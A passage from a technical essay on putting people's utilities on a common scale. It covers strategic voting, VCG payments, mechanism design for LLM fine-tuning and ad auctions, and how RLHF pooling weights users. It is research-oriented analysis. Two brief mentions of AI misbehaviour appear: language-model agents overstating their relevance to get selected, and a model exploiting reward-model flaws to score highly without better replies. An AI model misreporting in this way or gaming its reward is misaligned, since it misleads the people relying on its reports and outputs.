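If Uma expects this, she can exaggerate in the other direction. Reporting B as 10 raises its total to 0.592, and B wins again. Vic can then report B as 0, which lowers the total to 0.490, and D wins. Each lie gives the other person a reason to tell a bigger one, until they have rated B at opposite ends of the scale.

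In a large group, voters have a reason to give extreme scores straight away. One extra point for B slightly raises its chance of winning, and ten extra points raise it about ten times as much. A voter who prefers B to whatever it would probably displace should therefore give B the maximum, and any other voter should give it the minimum. Range voting then turns into approval voting, in which people only mark each option as acceptable or not. Nuñez and Laslier (2014) prove a general version of this result in *Preference intensity representation*. Two additive voting rules are strategically equivalent in large elections if they have the same "extremal" ballots, which are the ballots that aren't mixtures of other ballots and don't amount to abstaining. Their earlier paper, *Overstating* (2010), finds that voters in small electorates don't need to overstate. Vic, for example, could report B as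 5 and leave the other scores unchanged.

Inspecting people's preferences directly would stop them from lying, but an agent that can change its own values could then gain by adopting the extreme preferences it would otherwise have pretended to have.

### What variance normalisation prevents

Variance normalisation penalises exaggeration. Suppose Vic knows nothing about the other votes and considers all four holidays equally likely to win. If his influence again shifts each holiday's chance by a tenth for every standard deviation above or below his reported average, an honest report is worth 0.374 to him, while reporting B as 2 is worth 0.340.

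The lie does worse because variance normalisation fixes the sum of squared distances from the average. If Vic reports B as further from the average, the normalisation shrinks the gaps he cares about, such as the one between A and D. With that sum fixed, he gains most by reporting utilities proportional to his true ones. On the min-max scale, he can move B without shrinking the gaps between the other options.

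This argument requires everyone to assign the same probabilities to the options. The variance depends on the probabilities we assign, and honesty is best for Vic only if he shares them. If he believes that only B and D can win, he should make the gap between them as large as the variance allows, for instance by reporting (5, 0, 5, 10). With the weights above and an honest Uma, the winner is then A, the holiday Vic likes least, with 1.90 to D's 1.44.

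If Vic knows Uma's utilities, on the other hand, he can choose a lie that works.

| Vic's report for B | Min-max choice | Variance choice |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (true) | B | B |
| 5 | D | D |
| 2 | D | D |
| 0 | D | A |

Variance normalisation punishes the largest lie, which shrinks D's total so much that A overtakes it. It doesn't prevent the moderate ones.

The voting theorist Jameson Quinn raised a similar objection to variance normalisation, according to the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski. Quinn said that voters in real elections are far from sharing beliefs about the outcome, and that quadratic voting, a close relative of variance normalisation, encourages a particularly bad kind of strategic voting, for reasons Demski admitted to not fully understanding. Quinn also argued that a voting method should ultimately be judged by how good its outcomes are for the voters, rather than by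 how well it resists lying. Demski concluded that min-max was probably better in practice, since approval voting works fairly well even when everyone is strategic. That conclusion is reasonable for elections but less reassuring for Uma and Vic, who lose a good compromise if either of them marks it as unacceptable.

A lottery can remove the incentive to lie. If we draw Uma or Vic at random and let that person choose, neither gains by naming a false favourite. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses this rule, random dictatorship, as its main example of combining preferences honestly without payments. But the lottery can never choose B. Armstrong's random dictator scale can, because it adds utilities, but adding them makes Vic's lie worthwhile again.

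### Charging for influence

Payment has been hypothetical in most of the methods so far. If people actually have to pay, we can make honesty the best policy and still choose the compromise. The standard way to do this is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule, named after three economists who developed it between 1961 and 1973. Each person reports what every option is worth to them in money. The group chooses the option *x*\* with the highest total, and each person pays for the loss their participation causes the others,

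payment = (the others' highest possible total) − (the others' total at *x*\*).

Suppose Uma's and Vic's utilities are in dollars and have equal weight. The totals are $10 for A, $11 for B, $8 for C and $10 for D, so they go on B. Without Uma, Vic would have gone on D and gained $10 instead of $6, so Uma pays $4. Without Vic, Uma would have gone on A and gained $10 instead of $5, so Vic pays $5.

| | Value of B | Payment | Net gain |
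|---|---|---|---|
| Uma | $5 | $4 | $1 |
| Vic | $6 | $5 | $1 |

Vic can still get D by exaggerating, for example by reporting that it is worth $12 to him. But Uma would then lose her whole $10, so he would pay $10 for a holiday worth $10 to him and gain nothing.

Vic can't do better with any other lie. His net gain from any holiday is its value to him, plus its reported value to Uma, minus $10. He can't affect the $10, which is the most Uma could get without him. He therefore wants the holiday with the highest sum of his true value and Uma's reported value, and whatever Uma reports, the group will choose that holiday if he is honest. Economists call such a rule strategyproof because honesty is at least as good for each person as any lie, whatever the others do.

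The payments also replace the normalisation. We don't divide anyone's utilities by a stake, because the dollar is already the common unit.

### What the payments require

VCG requires each dollar to have the same value to a person, so that losing $5 always offsets a gain of $5. This is roughly true when the sums are small compared with what people own. A commenter on *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* pointed out that people who price simple games in dollars usually make this assumption without stating it. Even when it holds for each person, a dollar may matter less to Vic than to Uma, so VCG still favours the rich, as the dollar scale does.

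People must also be able to pay. If Vic has only $3, he can't afford the $5 that an honest report would cost him. To be sure he never owes more than he has, he would have to cap the value he reports for each holiday at $3. The totals would then be 10 for A, 8 for B and 3 each for C and D, and Uma would get A for only $3.

The third requirement is that the group finds the best option, because an incomplete search can reward people for lying to influence which options are checked. Suppose there are too many holidays to check, so the organiser adds up the values only for those that someone reports as a favourite. If both people are honest, the organiser compares A with D and misses B. Vic gains nothing from either, since A is worthless to him and D would cost him its full value. If he instead reports B as worth $11, the organiser compares A with B and chooses B. Vic then pays $5 for something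 worth $6 to him, so he gains $1 by lying.

Even when all three conditions hold, someone outside the group has to take the money. Uma and Vic pay a total of $9 for a holiday worth a total of $11 to them, which leaves each with a net gain of $1. Tossing a coin between A and D would have given each of them an expected $5. Unless the $9 goes to something they value, they would be better off with the coin. Returning each person's payment would restore the incentive to lie.

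The guarantee also doesn't cover lies that people coordinate. If Uma and Vic agree to report B as worth $15 and $16 respectively, B appears to be each person's favourite, so neither seems to impose a loss on the other. They go on B and pay nothing.

### Training one model for several groups

Researchers have applied these payments to language models, where the option is a whole model or a reply. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, consider several groups, such as the departments of a company, that share the cost of adapting one model to their needs. Each group reports its size and a reward model, which is a function that scores the language model's responses. The provider then trains the model to maximise

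*w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ − *D*,

where *w*ᵢ is the size of group *i*, *v*ᵢ is the average score its reward model gives to the trained model's responses, and *D* is a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

The scores have to be normalised here too. In one version they are at least 0 and the highest is 1. This is nearly the min-max scale, and it encourages the same kind of lie. Suppose a group's true score for its least favourite response is 0.3. If the group reports 0 instead, the trained model will give that response less often and the responses the group prefers more often. Sun and colleagues prove that without payments such a lie benefits the group whatever the other groups report, if its lowest score is above 0 and its scores aren't all equal. They also show that when the lowest score is already 0, some other lie will usually benefit the group.

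They remove the incentive to report falsely with a version of VCG that includes the penalty *D* in the others' total. Each group pays the highest value that total could reach without the group, minus the total's value under the model actually trained. Each group then does best by reporting its scores and size honestly, no honest group makes a loss, and no payment is negative. The scheme relies on adding the groups' values, so it doesn't extend to objectives such as the Nash product or helping the worst-off group.

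Small measurement errors do limited damage. If the provider measures every score to within ε, a group of *w* members can gain at most 2*w*ε by misreporting its scores. For a group of ten and an error of 0.01, the gain is at most 0.2, compared with the 10 that the best conceivable model would be worth to the group.

Computing the payments takes a lot of compute, because the provider has to find out which model it would have trained without each group. Five groups would require six training runs instead of one. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The provider can look for these alternative models among the intermediate versions saved during the main run, which needs no extra training but no longer strictly guarantees honesty. Or it can stop each extra run early, which preserves the guarantee but may produce negative payments.

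They tested the scheme with Llama-2 7B, a small open model from 2023. In one task, a group that wanted harmless responses shared an assistant with a group that wanted funny ones. In the other, the groups cared about the quality and the faithfulness of summaries. The group sizes were 3 and 7, 5 and 5, or 7 and 3. A group could lie by overstating its size or by exaggerating how far its scores differed from the other group's. Either lie got the group a model it liked better but raised its payment by more than it gained, so honesty was best in every case. The test covered only these two lies, and the provider chose from a fixed set of blended models instead of training a new one for each report, so the test illustrates the theorem more than it shows whether real customers would be honest.

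### Advertisers in the same reply

Advertising is the other main application, since advertisers already bid for influence. *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2023) proposes an auction for each token, the word or piece of a word that a model generates at each step. In its example, an airline and a resort share one advertisement for a trip to Hawaii. Each advertiser submits a bid and a language model that represents what it would like to say. The payments resemble those of a second-price auction, but the design assumes that advertisers may misreport their bids but not their models.

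*Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (Soumalias, Curry and Seuken, 2024) points out that an advertiser could win nearly every word of a sentence but lose the one that names its brand. The paper proposes MOSAIC, a mechanism that chooses between complete replies and accounts for the possibility that advertisers misreport their models. MOSAIC can't use ordinary VCG because nobody can search all possible replies for the best one, and under VCG an imperfect search can make lying profitable.

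MOSAIC instead generates a limited number of candidate replies and draws one by lot. Each reply's chance is proportional to

(π_ref/π_gen) × exp(*R*/τ),

where *R* is the reply's total reported value to the advertisers. The term π_ref is the probability that a reference model, which aims only to help the user, would write the reply, and π_gen is the probability that the model producing the candidates would. A larger τ keeps the result closer to the reference model.

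We can apply this to the holidays by treating them as four candidate replies that the two models are equally likely to write, with τ = 1. Vic's payment is set so that, if he is honest, his expected net gain is the logarithm of the sum of exp(*R*) over the holidays, minus the logarithm of the same sum without his values.

| Vic's report for B | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C | Chance of D | Worth to Vic | Payment | Net gain |
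|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (true) | 20.6% | 56.0% | 2.8% | 20.6% | 5.64 | 4.07 | 1.57 |
| 2 | 45.8% | 2.3% | 6.2% | 45.8% | 5.21 | 4.34 | 0.87 |

The lie more than doubles the chance of D, but it does the same for A, and Vic pays more for a worse lottery.

Advertisers do best to report their values honestly, even if the list of candidates leaves out much better replies. The lottery is exactly optimal for the candidates on the list, counting both the advertisers' values and closeness to the reference model. Vic can't gain by steering the search, because his reported values don't affect which candidates are on the list.

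In practice, however, the advertisers have some influence over the list. The reference model rarely mentions brands, so Soumalias and colleagues generate the candidates with a model that is given short descriptions supplied by the advertisers. They say the descriptions should be accurate and easy to verify, and compare them to those that websites tune for search engines. The proof covers the values advertisers report for a given list, but not the descriptions used to produce the list.

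They tested MOSAIC on 50 user questions with two advertisers each, running every question 25 times. With the descriptions, four candidates gave better results than 20 did without them, and 20 nearly matched the theoretical optimum. The method took about as much computation as five ordinary queries. But the advertisers and their values were artificial. An advertiser's value for a reply was the logarithm of the ratio of the reply's probability under the advertiser's model to its probability under the reference model. Subtracting payments from this value assumes that it measures money, and at the same rate for every advertiser.

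### Cheaper and less exact payments

More recent designs differ mainly in how they deal with the computation that exact payments require. *LLM-Auction* (2025) shows that its auction has a payment rule that rewards honesty, but finds that the rule takes too much computation and instead charges advertisers what they bid. An advertiser that maximises profit will then bid less than its true value, but one that maximises value subject to a minimum return on its spending still does best by reporting honestly.

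*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) keeps VCG but applies it to the platform's estimates of what each placement is worth, so bidders could still gain from lying, in proportion to the errors in those estimates. *Incentive-Aware Multi-Fidelity Optimization for Generative Advertising in Large Language Models* (2026) reduces the computation VCG requires by reusing information from replies already evaluated. *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* (2026) runs a separate auction for each segment of a reply and counts ordinary content as part of the total value, so an advertisement is included only if it adds more value than it displaces. This gives some weight to the user's interest in a useful reply, although the user doesn't bid.

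Payments can also discourage false reports by competing AI systems. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), language-model agents report how relevant they are to a task, and the system selects those with the highest reports. The design adds a VCG-style payment and directly checks a few reports, so an agent loses more if it gets selected by overstating its relevance.

### Honest answers to simple questions

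Few people could state what every option is worth to them in dollars. Choosing between two options is easier, and developers commonly train language models on such comparisons. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that people can also lie when making these comparisons to steer the model. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2026; first released October 2025) combines comparisons with payments. A planner asks each person to compare *K* pairs of options, estimates that person's costs from the answers, and applies VCG to the estimates.

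The most a person can gain by answering dishonestly shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*K*, where *K* is the number of questions, so asking four times as many questions roughly halves it. If the planner alternates between asking questions and making decisions over *T* rounds, the total gain from lying grows no faster than about *T*^(2/3). The average gain per round therefore falls towards zero as *T* grows.

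Landolt and colleagues tested the method in a simulated electricity market, not on language models. A planner paid households to change their heating or cooling when the grid needed it, and one household overstated or understated its costs in its answers. With 1,000 questions per household, overstating costs raised that household's utility by up to 0.22 when the planner paid households their estimated costs. With VCG payments, the largest gain from any of the four lies tested was 0.03.

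The method still has to find the scale of each person's costs, and it does so by an assumption about how consistently people choose. In the standard model it uses, the probability of preferring the cheaper of two options is

1/(1 + e^(−βΔ)),

where Δ is the difference in cost and β measures how consistent the person is. The planner assumes that β is known and sets it to 1. If Uma's costs differ by 1 and her β is 1, she prefers the cheaper option 73% of the time. If Vic's costs also differ by 1 but his β is 2, he prefers it 88% of the time, and the planner concludes that his costs differ by 2. Both have answered honestly, but Vic's interests now count for twice as much as Uma's because he makes up his mind more firmly.

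## Applying the method to AI systems that serve many people

The designer of an AI system has to choose a common scale whenever the system must base one decision on several utility functions. This happens when a chatbot learns from thousands of users and has to weigh one user's wishes against another's. It can also happen when a personal assistant serves only one user, because that user's values can conflict and the assistant may be unsure which to follow. Designers rarely state which scale they use, and often the training method already determines it.

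### One person's conflicting preferences

Armstrong addressed the assistant's problem in a 2019 research agenda on turning a person's preferences into a utility function. The Future of Life Institute, which interviewed him about it, describes the proposal as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI infers people's preferences from their behaviour. The AI does most of the inferring, and people supply the assumptions, the definitions and the procedure for combining the results.

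The AI starts from partial preferences, the judgements people make when they compare imagined situations. Someone might think a quiet evening would be better than a party. Each judgement covers a small part of life, and many of them conflict. Armstrong's *Full toy model for preference learning* combines a simple agent's contradictory and underdefined preferences, along with its preferences about its own preferences, into one utility function. Working through the example made Armstrong suspect there was a cleaner way to combine them.

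Normalisation matters when the AI adds preferences together. Armstrong imagines an AI that ends all meaningful contact between people because contact is sometimes painful. He expects the procedure to prevent this because most of a person's partial preferences would count against it, but that depends on how the preferences are scaled. Suppose a person has one preference for avoiding pain and ten for different kinds of company. If we divide each by its stake and weight them equally, ending all contact gains at most 1 and loses up to 10. If we add them without normalising, and the pain function runs from 0 to 20 while the others run from 0 to 1, the gain of 20 from ending all contact outweighs the loss of 10.

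Equal stakes also create a problem, because the result depends on how the AI counts preferences. If it treats the ten kinds of company as a single preference, the two sides tie. Someone still has to weight each preference by how much it matters to the person.

One reader objected that if people write the combining procedure and the AI only receives the resulting utility function, the AI's intelligence can't guarantee a good result. Armstrong replied that the AI would get a definition of the ideal procedure and a list of valid ways to approximate it. In that case, the choice of scale belongs in the definition, and a more intelligent AI would only apply it more accurately.

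In *Combining individual preference utility functions*, Armstrong considers how to combine the preferences of a whole population. The obvious approach is to weight each person's utility function by some measure of its intensity and add them. One argument against this is that many preferences concern how other people live, including which religious or cultural beliefs they hold. Suppose keeping her religion is worth 1 to a woman, and each of a hundred neighbours would gain 0.02 if she gave it up. The neighbours' gains total 2, so the sum favours her giving it up. Normalising everyone's utilities doesn't remove such preferences, so a designer has to decide separately whether to count them.

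### The unit in human comparisons

Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback to learn from many users. People see two replies to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Developers train a reward model to score replies so that the scores predict these choices, then train the chatbot to write replies that score highly.

The standard reward model assumes that people's choices follow the formula that made Vic's interests count for twice as much as Uma's because he chose more firmly. It is called the Bradley–Terry model, and here its measure of consistency, β, is 1 for everyone. Used in reverse, it turns the frequency *p* of a choice into a gap in utility,

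Δ = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

| How often the person picks the preferred reply | Gap in utility |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 73% | 1 |
| 88% | 2 |
| 95% | 2.9 |
| 99% | 4.6 |

This removes the arbitrary multiplier. One unit is the difference in utility between two replies at which a person picks the better one 73% of the time. This scale has some advantages over scaling by stakes, because it doesn't depend on a worst outcome, a default or a list of everything the system might do.

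Suppose 70% of users favour reply *a* by 1 and the other 30% favour reply *b* by 3. For every hundred users, *a* is worth 70 × 1 = 70 and *b* is worth 30 × 3 = 90, so the sum of utilities favours *b*. But developers usually pool the comparisons as if one person had made them all. The majority picks *a* 73% of the time and the minority picks it 5% of the time, so *a* wins

0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.047 = 0.526,

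or about 53% of the comparisons. The reward model therefore gives *a* the higher score.

Stronger feelings in the minority would not change this. If the minority favoured *b* by a million units of utility, they would pick it every time, but *a* would still win 51% of the comparisons. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) uses a similar example to show that pooling can do unlimited harm.

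### Whether consistency measures a stake

The pooled model makes a mistake here only if the minority has three times as much at stake. Consistent choices are weak evidence of that. Almost anyone would choose $10.01 over $10.00 every time, although only a cent is at stake. With years of life at stake, the same person might waver between two cancer treatments because the evidence is hard to interpret. The Bradley–Terry scale would show a large gap for the cent and a small one for the treatments.

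Differences between people cause the same problem. Perhaps the minority in the example are more careful readers, and the choice matters equally to everyone. They would still pick *b* 95% of the time. If we correct for their care by dividing their gap by 3, the sum is 70 to 30 in favour of *a*. The comparisons are identical in both cases, so we can't determine which reply is better by collecting more of them. We might be able to by asking what people would give up for their preferred reply, provided the sacrifice is equally large for everyone.

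Pooled data don't even reliably identify the option with the higher total utility. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that populations with different total utilities can produce exactly the same win rates. In the example, *a* would also win 52.6% of the comparisons if every user favoured it by 0.1, but it would then have the higher total utility.

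Asking everyone the same question twice would distinguish these two populations. If people don't remember their earlier answers, they repeat them about 70% of the time in the divided population and 50% of the time in the uniform one. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the mixture of preferences in a population. Response times can also help show how strong a preference is. However, the developer has to record which answers came from the same person, and the resulting utilities are still in units of consistency.

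### What pooling rewards

If the reward model can give each reply any score, pooled training ranks replies by their Borda score, the share of comparisons a reply would win against a randomly drawn alternative. Halpern and colleagues point out that this favours widely acceptable replies over divisive ones. The ranking also fails Armstrong's clone test. Suppose 60% of people prefer *b* to *a*, 90% prefer *a* to a weak reply *c*, and 75% prefer *b* to *c*. Then *b* ranks first, but adding a paraphrase of *c* moves *a* ahead of it, as the table shows.

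| Versions of *c* | Score of *a* | Score of *b* | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| one | (40 + 90)/2 = 65% | (60 + 75)/2 = 67.5% | *b* |
| two | (40 + 90 + 90)/3 = 73.3% | (60 + 75 + 75)/3 = 70% | *a* |

Language models constantly produce paraphrases, so this problem arises in practice. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to replies with many close neighbours. In the example, the two versions of *c* would share one reply's weight, and *b* would stay ahead. The designer has to decide how similar two replies must be to count as neighbours.

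In practice a reward model computes its scores from features that many replies share, and this can cause worse errors. Halpern and colleagues cite a proof that such a model can rank one reply below another even when every annotator prefers the first.

They also report a worst case for pooling, assuming that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone follows the Bradley–Terry model with the same β. When β is large, the pooled method can achieve only about 1/β of the best achievable average utility. No method that uses one comparison per person can guarantee more than about 2/β. Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a model to win at least half its comparisons against any other model, reaches that limit without scoring replies. It would still choose *a* in the 70–30 example, because *a* wins most comparisons. The guarantee also requires utilities between 0 and 1, so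 it doesn't cover cases where a minority has a million times as much at stake.

### How strongly held preferences count

Aouad and colleagues also work out how much each person counts when the comparisons involve many different replies. They assume that utility is a weighted sum of a reply's features, and that the feature differences between compared replies follow a normal distribution. Under these assumptions, pooled training finds a weighted average of people's utility functions. A person's weight is the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over the comparisons, where *p* is the probability that the person picks the first reply. This product is 0.20 when *p* is 73% and less than 0.05 when *p* is 95%, so people whose choices are more predictable get less weight.

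Aouad and colleagues conclude that people with the strongest preferences are ignored in the limit, but their formula implies a milder effect, because even a passionate person values some pairs of replies almost equally. A person's influence is their weight multiplied by the size of their utilities, which we can measure by the standard deviation of the difference in utility between two compared replies.

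| Standard deviation of the gap | Influence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.40 |

Someone whose utilities are ten times larger has about twice the influence, and further increases add almost nothing. Once people answer firmly, each counts as if we had divided their utilities by the standard deviation of their gaps, which is variance normalisation. This follows from Aouad and colleagues' formula, though they don't draw the conclusion themselves. Under these assumptions, a developer who pools firm answers is already using one of the scales that philosophers have proposed for moral theories.

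### Counting majorities

Ordinary training penalises a reward model's wrong predictions more heavily the more confident they were. Aouad and colleagues propose an alternative, the sign estimator, which penalises all wrong predictions equally. This trains the reward model to agree with the majority on each pair of replies.

The sign estimator finds the reply with the higher average utility if people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. Suppose half the users favour *a* by 1 and half favour *b* by 3. On average *b* is ahead by 1, and each group is 2 away from that average. *a* wins only 39% of the comparisons, so the majority correctly favours *b*. In the 70–30 example the spread isn't symmetrical, and the sign estimator picks *a*, as ordinary training does.

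Aouad and colleagues tested the method on 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. The language model GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each simulated person was to prefer one answer to the other in 43,834 pairs. The researchers then measured the angle between the learned utility function and the true average, where 0° is a perfect match and 90° means no relation. The angle was 63° with ordinary training and 41° with the sign estimator. Disagreement with the average person's choices fell from about 12% to 8%, even though the simulated preferences weren't symmetrical.

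The true average in this test was in Bradley–Terry units and came from probabilities that a language model supplied. The result therefore shows that the method recovers an average on the consistency scale better than ordinary training does, but not that this average reflects how much people care. The sign estimator partly avoids the question of units, since it recovers only the ranking of replies and not the size of the gaps between them.

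### Gains over a coin toss

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* estimates a separate Bradley–Terry utility function for each person and adds the utilities in Bradley–Terry units. It measures a person's welfare as the gain over a model that chooses between two replies by tossing a coin. In the 70–30 example, always choosing *b* lowers each majority user's welfare by 0.5 and raises each minority user's by 1.5, an average gain of 0.1. Always choosing *a* gives an average loss of 0.1. A model that chooses *a* 53% of the time is very slightly worse than the coin.

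The paper proves that pooled training gives everyone the same expected welfare as picking a random annotator for each question and copying their answer. Annotators can therefore gain by exaggerating their preferences. If the majority always picked *a*, instead of 73% of the time, the model would choose *a* 71% of the time. Once everyone always picks the option they prefer, the result is the random dictatorship that the paper recommends because nobody can gain by lying.

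Honesty has a price, which the paper measures on four sets of real human choices.

| Choices | Welfare lost by random dictatorship | Average majority margin |
|---|---|---|
| kidney allocation | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| language-model replies | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| food donations | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| trolley problems | 41.8% | 0.41 |

The margin is the average difference between the shares of people on the larger and smaller sides of a question, so the loss is greatest where people are most divided. In the data from 2,387 people on language-model replies, random dictatorship, pooled training and even maximising the sum of utilities each left some people worse off than a coin toss would have.

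To prevent such losses, the paper lets a designer set a minimum for each person. One version limits a person's loss to a share, such as 5%, of what they would gain if the model always followed them instead of the coin. This gain is the mean-max stake. In the 70–30 example, the model can choose *b* at most 52.5% of the time, since a majority user can lose only 5% of 0.5. Multiplying the majority's utilities by ten would not change the limit. The designer still maximises a sum in Bradley–Terry units, so the stake limits each person's loss but does not set the scale of the utilities in the sum.

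Estimating each person's utilities separately also introduces a bias. The paper's statistical method pulls estimates towards zero when there are few answers. In the simplest case, each person answers one question repeatedly. Someone who picks the same option 19 times out of 20 gets an estimated utility gap of 1.8, while someone who picks it 190 times out of 200 gets 2.7, despite being equally consistent. If we add these utilities, the second person's preference counts 50% more just because they answered more questions.

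### Weights for heart transplants

*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) does not use the consistency scale. In the study, 26 people from academic communities compared possible results of the American system for allocating donor hearts. Each result consisted of six measures, such as life years gained per donor, survival on the waiting list and transplant rates for disadvantaged patients. About 40 comparisons per person produced that person's weight for each measure.

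The comparisons determine only the ratios between a person's weights, so Zilberstein and colleagues need to normalise the weights before averaging across people. They scale each person's weights so that the squares add up to 1, and mention scaling the weights to add up to 1 as an alternative. This choice can change the decision. Suppose one person cares only about life years and another cares equally about all six measures, each of which runs from 0 to 1. Policy X raises life years by 0.1, and policy Y raises each of the other five measures by 0.1. Y scores higher on the averaged weights if the squares add up to 1, but X scores higher if the weights add up to 1.

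| What adds up to 1 | Second person's weight on each measure | Total for X | Total for Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| squares of the weights | 0.41 | 0.141 | 0.204 | Y |
| weights | 0.17 | 0.117 | 0.083 | X |

Both scales correspond to ones philosophers have discussed. Dividing by the sum of a person's weights gives the min-max scale if every combination of values is possible, because that sum is what they would pay to move every measure from its worst value to its best. Dividing by the square root of the sum of the squared weights gives variance normalisation if the six measures vary independently and by the same amount. Both results depend on where the researchers put 0 and 1 for each measure.

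Another advantage of making the weights add up to 1 is that an equal rise in all six measures is then worth the same to everyone. This gives the utilities a common unit, so they pass Caradonna and Raines's gradient test. The scale based on squares would almost certainly fail that test with 26 people and only six measures.

The group's final weights add up to 1, with 0.37 for life years gained, 0.28 for waiting-list survival and 0.04 for the distance a heart travels. Zilberstein and colleagues trained an allocation policy to maximise the group's utility and tested it on records from April to December 2019. It achieved 95% of the utility possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66% for the existing American policy. A simple rule that always chose the patient expected to gain the most life years achieved 92%, so most of the improvement came from the measure with the largest weight. These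 percentages are calculated with the group's own utility function, and a different normalisation would change them.

### Using Armstrong's stakes directly

Ecoffet and Lehman had already built a normalisation into reinforcement learning in 2020, for an agent unsure which moral theory is right. Their method scaled votes by variance. Szabo and colleagues, and Szabo and Modgil, later looked for other ways to handle extreme or unequal stakes.

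None of these systems uses the question in *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* to set its scale, although the mean-max stake appears in the limits on harm and the min-max stake appears in the alternative weights for heart transplants. To use stakes directly, a designer would need utilities for each person or group, measured over more than one question. If the stakes in the 70–30 example covered only its single question, each user's min-max stake would equal their gap, and *a* would win by 70 to 30.

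Suppose instead that the stakes cover ten questions, and that majority users have a gap of 1 on each. Each has a stake of 10, so each gives *a* a normalised advantage of 0.1. If minority users care only about the question in dispute, each has a stake of 3 and gives *b* an advantage of 1, so *b* wins by 30 to 7. If they have a gap of 3 on all ten questions, each has a stake of 30 and gives *b* an advantage of 0.1, so *a* wins by 7 to 3. Normalising by stakes compares this question with everything else each person cares about, and we can't make that comparison from how firmly they answer this question alone.

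For the random dictator scale, the designer could train one model for each group and score every model with every group's reward model. The table gives invented average scores for two groups of equal weight.

| | Model trained for group 1 | Model trained for group 2 | Average | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1's score | 8 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Group 2's score | 30 | 50 | 40 | 10 |

The designer would divide group 1's scores by 3 and group 2's by 10, then train the final model on the sum. Five groups would require five extra models and 25 average scores. The main danger is that a model can learn to exploit flaws in a reward model and score highly without writing better replies. If such exploitation raised group 2's score for its own model from 50 to 90, the group's stake would rise from 10 to 30, and it would lose two thirds of its influence because of flaws in its reward model. Stakes would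 also change as models became more capable, so the designer would have to decide when to measure them again.

### A checklist for designers and auditors

A designer should state:

- whose preferences count, with what weights, and whether preferences about other people's lives are included;
- what one unit of utility means, such as a level of consistency, the gap between a person's best and worst options, or an amount of some good;
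- which questions, options and ranges the scale covers, and how likely each is;
- when the system measures the scale, what abilities it assumes, and what would trigger a new measurement;
- how the system treats people who gave few answers or have almost nothing at stake.

An auditor can then run these tests:

- Multiply one group's utilities by ten before normalisation. If the decisions change, the system isn't removing arbitrary units.
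- Add paraphrases of a weak reply and check whether the ranking of the others changes.
- Repeat some questions to the same people. In the kidney data, people changed their answers to 6.9% of repeated questions. If one group is much more consistent than another, check whether it also has more at stake by some other measure, such as time or money.
- Look for pairs of replies on which everyone agrees, and check that the reward model agrees too.
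- Let one group exaggerate its answers and measure how much it gains.
- Compare each group's results with a coin toss, to find groups that the system leaves worse off.
- Recompute the decisions on at least one other defensible scale and publish the share that change.
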